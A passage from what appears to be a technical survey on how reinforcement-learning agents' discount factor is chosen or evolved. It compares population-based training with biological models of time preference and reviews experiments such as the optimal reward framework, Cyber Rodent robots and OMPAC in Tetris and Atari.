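- *When Greedy Wins* (2025) uses γ = 1 within a response and 0.95 from one turn to the next. In a variant with rewards from an algorithm, training does not need cumulative rewards, and the second value is 0.
- *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) has one discount factor for steps within an episode and another for later episodes. Like the lifetime return of Zheng and colleagues, the second gives an agent credit in one episode for information that helps in the next.

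Recent work comes close to learning γ for language models but does not select it by performance. In *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026) use a formula that shortens the horizon when the model is uncertain about its next token. Their preferred version applies the formula only to responses that did worse than others to the same problem. On school mathematics problems, this version matched the standard method's peak accuracy and made training steadier. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) has an outer loop, but uses it to learn how random the model's choice of words should be. According to the survey, adaptive schedules for γ have yet to be applied systematically to language models.

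The rising schedules used in games may not suit this kind of training. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that starting γ below 1 would shrink the reward for a correct answer, which is usually the only useful signal, and that changing γ would keep altering the scale of the rewards. An outer loop might still find a useful value. But if it selected γ by the accuracy of the answers, and the only reward came at the end, the selected value would mostly reflect how far the model can shorten its responses before it makes more mistakes, rather than how far ahead it plans.

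## The comparison with natural selection

Population-based training takes much of its vocabulary from evolution, including "fitness", "mutation" and "population". Biologists and economists have worked out how strongly natural selection should lead organisms to discount the future. The main reason they give for discounting does not apply to most of the agents described so far.

### Growth plus mortality

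A parent that delays having an offspring by a year may die first. Even if it survives, the rest of a growing population has had another year to multiply, so one newborn makes up a smaller share of the total. In a population that grows at rate r, an offspring born when its parent is aged x therefore counts for the parent's fitness by

e^(−rx) × (the parent's chance of surviving to age x)

If the mortality rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving to age x is e^(−μx), and the full weight on reproduction at that age is e^(−(r + μ)x). Selection then favours organisms that discount reproduction at the rate r + μ, a yearly discount factor of γ = e^(−(r + μ)).

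| Growth r | Mortality μ | γ per year | Effective horizon | Weight of an offspring born 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.970 | 34 years | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.990 | 100 years | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | unlimited | 1 |
| −1% | 1% | 1 | unlimited | 1 |

With 2% growth and 1% mortality, two offspring later are worth more than one now only if the delay is shorter than about 23 years. With neither growth nor mortality, there is no discounting, so two later offspring are always worth more than one now. In the last row, the population shrinks, so a later newborn makes up a larger share of the total, which exactly offsets the risk that the parent dies first.

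Samuelson and Robson (2007), in *The Evolution of Intertemporal Preferences*, give an example of the basic result. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, a paper that appeared in a journal the following year, derive it for a population in which individuals can reproduce at several ages. They also point out that growth and mortality are not independent. If m(x) is the average number of offspring at age x, the growth rate is the r that solves

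Σ e^(−(r + μ)x) m(x) = 1

Only the sum r + μ appears in this equation, so the birth rates alone determine that sum. If mortality rises from 1% to 2% at every age while birth rates stay the same, growth falls from 2% to 1% and the discount rate remains 3%. In this model, higher mortality does not make selection favour impatience, as long as mortality is the same at every age. The row with no growth and no mortality also requires the organisms to have fewer offspring, an average of one each.

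### What shared risk changes

Robson and Samuelson cite estimates, based on present-day hunter-gatherers, that annual mortality during human evolution ranged from about 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty, while average population growth was close to zero. Adding the two, as the rule requires, gives humans a discount rate of about 1% to 4% a year, but some studies of people's choices find rates as high as 12% to 20%.

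Their explanation is that many deaths are not independent. A hard winter or an epidemic kills many individuals at once, which slows a population's long-run growth even if the average death rate stays the same. Suppose everyone survives in half of all years and half the population dies in the others. Average survival is 75%, but over one good year and one bad one, the surviving share is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as if 71% survived each year. If deaths were independent, the share would be 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56.

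If a bad year is equally dangerous at every age, it doesn't change the value of an early birth relative to a late one. Selection therefore favours the same discount rate as it would with independent deaths, but the population grows more slowly. In the example, the discount rate ends up about 6 percentage points above the sum of actual growth and average mortality, so the organisms look too impatient to an observer who adds up growth and mortality, even though the shared risk hasn't changed their discount rate.

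When shared risks affect some ages more than others, the discount rate can also change over a lifetime. Robson and Samuelson find that it falls with age under conditions they consider plausible and rises under other assumptions. In either case the rate depends on age, so an individual would not plan to wait and then change its mind when the time came.

### Population-based training item by item

The biological model and PBT both copy successful individuals with small changes, but they differ in most other respects.

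| | Biological model | PBT |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Long-run growth of a line of descendants | A score or win rate, usually undiscounted |
| What offspring inherit | The parent's pattern of reproduction | Learned network weights, and settings with small changes |
| Population size | So large that chance averages out, and free to grow | Fixed, often between 8 and 32 |
| Death | Strikes at a constant rate, whatever the individual does | Another agent's copy replaces an agent that loses a comparison |
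| Generation | The time from birth to reproduction | The training between two comparisons, such as a million steps |

Fitness in biology is a count of descendants, whereas in population-based training the researchers choose a measure and the program copies the agents that do well on it.

The other large difference is that a copied agent starts with everything the other agent has learned, whereas an animal's genes do not contain what its parents learned. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during life Lamarckian. An animal's inherited γ has to serve it throughout its life, so selection would favour a compromise between the needs of different ages. In PBT, a γ only has to suit the present stage of training, because the agents never restart training.

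Training each generation from scratch would also prevent a value of γ from spreading along with a lucky agent's weights, which can happen in PBT. But every generation would have to repeat all the learning.

The growth-plus-mortality rule applies, at least roughly, to PBT itself. Suppose the program replaces a quarter of the agents in each round. The population doesn't grow, so r = 0, and an average agent has a 75% chance of surviving the round. A copy made one round later therefore counts 0.75 times as much, which gives a horizon of four rounds, or 4 million training steps if a round lasts a million steps. At the same rate of discounting, a reward at the end of a 1,000-step episode would keep 99.97% of its weight.

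PBT therefore favours early success over late success on the timescale of training, but within an episode this effect is far too small to explain a γ of 0.99. The calculation is rough because replacement in PBT depends on performance, while the biological model treats death as accidental.

### Discounting inside and outside fitness

The most important difference is in why discounting helps. When fitness is the undiscounted score, as in most of the reinforcement learning experiments, a lower γ helps only if it makes learning easier or corrects for some other weakness in the agent. An agent with no such weakness would do at least as well with γ = 1. But an organism that could predict its whole life perfectly would still do best to discount reproduction at r + μ, because early offspring contribute more to its fitness.

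Many games have a counterpart to mortality, but it is separate from γ. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of dying at each step, whatever it does. It survives to collect a point due in 100 steps only 37% of the time, and its average undiscounted score already reflects this. It also experiences these deaths in training, so it can learn about the risk with γ = 1. If it also used γ = 0.99, it would count the risk twice, and its horizon would shrink from 100 steps to 50.

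Population growth has no such counterpart, because a point adds the same amount to the score no matter when the agent earns it. An outer loop could include growth by simulating animals that copy themselves whenever they have eaten enough, in a world with room for more. If the population doubled every 1,000 steps, a copy made 1,000 steps later would count half as much. Selection would then favour a γ of about 0.9993, a horizon of roughly 1,400 steps, even among animals that learned perfectly.

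The evolutionary models of Dasgupta and Maskin and of Sozou resemble PBT more closely. They assume that the goal of evolution is to maximise total undiscounted consumption. Animals discount in these models because food may disappear before they can eat it, for example when a rival takes it. Robson and Samuelson object that the goal should itself be derived from population growth, and that growth gives a reason to discount even if nothing is uncertain.

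This limits what the PBT results can show about animals. If a population of agents settled at γ = 0.99 under an undiscounted score, that would be evidence about how those agents learn, but it would not show that evolution should make animals equally impatient. Conversely, the growth-plus-mortality rule gives no reason to expect a low γ in a fixed-size population selected by an undiscounted score.

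### A goal for a limited learner

The way evolution shapes what animals want is a closer parallel. Robson and Samuelson note that people don't calculate how each decision will affect their reproduction, but instead have preferences for food, shelter and status, which evolution shaped through their effects on reproduction. Goals other than fitness can therefore still serve an animal well.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise in 2010. In their optimal reward framework, an agent A learns throughout its life from a reward function ρ, and a separate fitness function F scores the life that results. The optimal reward function is

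ρ\* = the ρ that maximises E[F(life of agent A with reward ρ)]

where E stands for the average over many environments and lifetimes. The obvious choice for ρ is fitness itself, for example 1 point for each meal if fitness is the number of meals. By definition, the optimal reward does at least as well as this, and it can do much better if the agent has limits that keep it from maximising fitness directly.

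One of their experiments shows how large the difference can be. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a three-by-three grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from there. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, but the model is based on the false assumption that the bird senses the full state of its surroundings at every step, so it predicts food where the bird found food before.

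The researchers searched over two reward weights, one for eating and one for taking an action that the bird had not taken recently in the same place. They averaged the results over 200 simulated lives.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

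A bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. The best reward put most of its weight on novelty, and the bird searched the corridors systematically. Its model of the worms' locations was still wrong, but the reward made up for that.

Singh and colleagues kept γ at 0.99 throughout and emphasise that it belongs to the agent and doesn't enter the fitness calculation. Because γ was fixed, the experiment is not evidence about which γ evolution would choose. But the same definition applies if γ takes the place of ρ. The best γ is then the one that gives a particular agent the highest fitness, given its limits, and it can be well below 1 even though fitness is undiscounted. The view that learning limits favour a shorter horizon relies on the same reasoning.

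A second experiment is more relevant to foresight. An agent lived for 20,000 steps in a small world with two boxes, which contained food only during the second half of its life. The best reward function penalized a hungry agent less when it opened a box (−0.01) than when it did not (−0.05). The agents spent the first half of their lives learning to reach and open the boxes, and were ready when the food appeared. Their horizon was only 100 steps, but a higher γ would not have prepared them in this way. An agent that has never found food in a box has no experience to predict it from, and only selection over many lifetimes could supply that information.

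Like the rewards that Zheng and colleagues trained for a whole lifetime, evolved rewards can therefore produce long-term behaviour without a long horizon.

### Settings evolved in robots

Researchers in Japan and Sweden came closer to natural selection with the Cyber Rodent, a rat-like robot 22 centimetres long that recharges itself from battery packs and exchanges "genes" with other robots by infrared light. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2007; journal publication 2011), each robot hosts a group of virtual agents that take turns controlling it and learn to find batteries and to mate. No program ranks the agents by a fitness score. An agent can reproduce only by mating with an agent in another robot, and its chance of producing offspring depends on its energy level when it mates.

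The offspring inherit the settings for learning but not what their parents learned, so this system is Darwinian, whereas PBT is Lamarckian. It still lacks the growth term. Offspring enter the next generation whether their parents mated early or late, so mating early gives no head start. It can help only in other ways, for example if the agent would later have run out of energy.

In *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, Elfwing lists γ among the relevant learning settings, each of which was a gene, but highlights trends in other settings. The randomness of the agents' actions quickly evolved to zero. Across 20 simulated runs, λ was smaller in agents that mated more often. Elfwing suggests that these agents had evolved better shaping rewards, which gave them quicker feedback on whether they were doing well, so they had less need to pass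 rewards back to earlier actions.

In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya evolved shaping rewards and learning settings for a foraging task and a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The same two trends appeared. On the hill problem, the best evolved combination reached a reliable policy more than 60 times faster. The thesis's summary of this study again gives no trend for γ. An earlier Cyber Rodent study evolved only the learning rate and the randomness of actions.

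These results show that evolution can reduce an agent's reliance on delayed feedback by improving its rewards, but they don't establish whether evolution also changes the horizon.

Work at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology focused on the discount factor. The *ncu FY2012 Annual Report 14* compares simulated agents that evolved a separate discount factor for each state with agents that evolved under a constant one. It shows the evolved discount factors only as colours on a map of the environment, without numbers, so it is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence for longer or shorter horizons.

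### Evolved discount factors in Tetris and Atari

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition*, report how γ changed. Their method, OMPAC, resembles PBT and dates from the same year. Twelve learners play the same game in generations of 100 episodes. After each generation, the best learner continues unchanged, and copies of learners chosen in proportion to their total undiscounted scores fill the other 11 places. The copies keep the learned weights, but each setting has a 10% chance of mutating.

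For values of γ above 0.5, a typical mutation changes 1 − γ by 5%. Small steps up and down are therefore about equally likely, so mutation alone does little to push γ in either direction. In every game, γ started at about 0.99.

| Game | Path of γ | Final average γ | Final horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris with only S and Z pieces | Roughly stable | 0.9908 | 109 pieces |
| Tetris on a 10-by-10 board | Fell to about 0.98, then rose | 0.9886 | 88 pieces |
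| Alien (Atari) | Fell, then rose | 0.9953 | 213 steps (14 seconds) |
| Amidar (Atari) | Roughly stable | 0.9880 | 83 steps (6 seconds) |
| Assault (Atari) | Rose throughout | 0.9973 | 370 steps (25 seconds) |

The horizon ended well above its starting value of 100 steps in two games and within 20% of it in the other three. In the two games where γ first fell and later rose, it changed as one would expect if poor early value estimates favour a short horizon. Even the longest final horizon, 25 seconds in Assault, was much shorter than the five-minute limit on an episode. By the end of training, the best agent survived the full five minutes in 88 of 100 test episodes, so it could reach late rewards.

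Chance could explain much of this. Over 2,000 generations, one line of descent would collect up to about 200 mutations of γ. If γ had no effect on the score, 200 random changes of 5% would typically double or halve the horizon, and the rise in Alien is about that size. The horizon rose nearly fourfold in Assault, but that result comes from one population of 12 learners that copied one another, so it is weak evidence on its own.

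OMPAC improved the scores in all five games. The average score rose from 263 to 345 in the simpler version of Tetris and from 4,900 to 9,000 on the 10-by-10 board, and the final average in Alien rose from 1,370 to 3,798. But Elfwing and colleagues evolved five settings at once, and the learning rate fell roughly tenfold or more in every game. The comparison agents also learned alone, so they couldn't copy a better learner. The gains therefore can't be credited to γ, particularly in Amidar and the two versions of Tetris, where γ ended close to its starting value.

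Some populations in the simpler version of Tetris also started from bad settings. Agents that kept γ at 0.8 and reduced the randomness of their moves very slowly averaged 3 points. With OMPAC, a population that started from the same settings averaged 270. When γ started at 0.9 with the same slow reduction, agents averaged 84 points without OMPAC and 267 with it.

The paper reports scores for these runs but not the final γ, and the agents could have improved just by becoming less random. If γ rose from 0.8 to 0.99, the horizon lengthened twentyfold, from 5 pieces to 100. That is much more than drift would normally produce, so selection on the horizon would be the most likely explanation.
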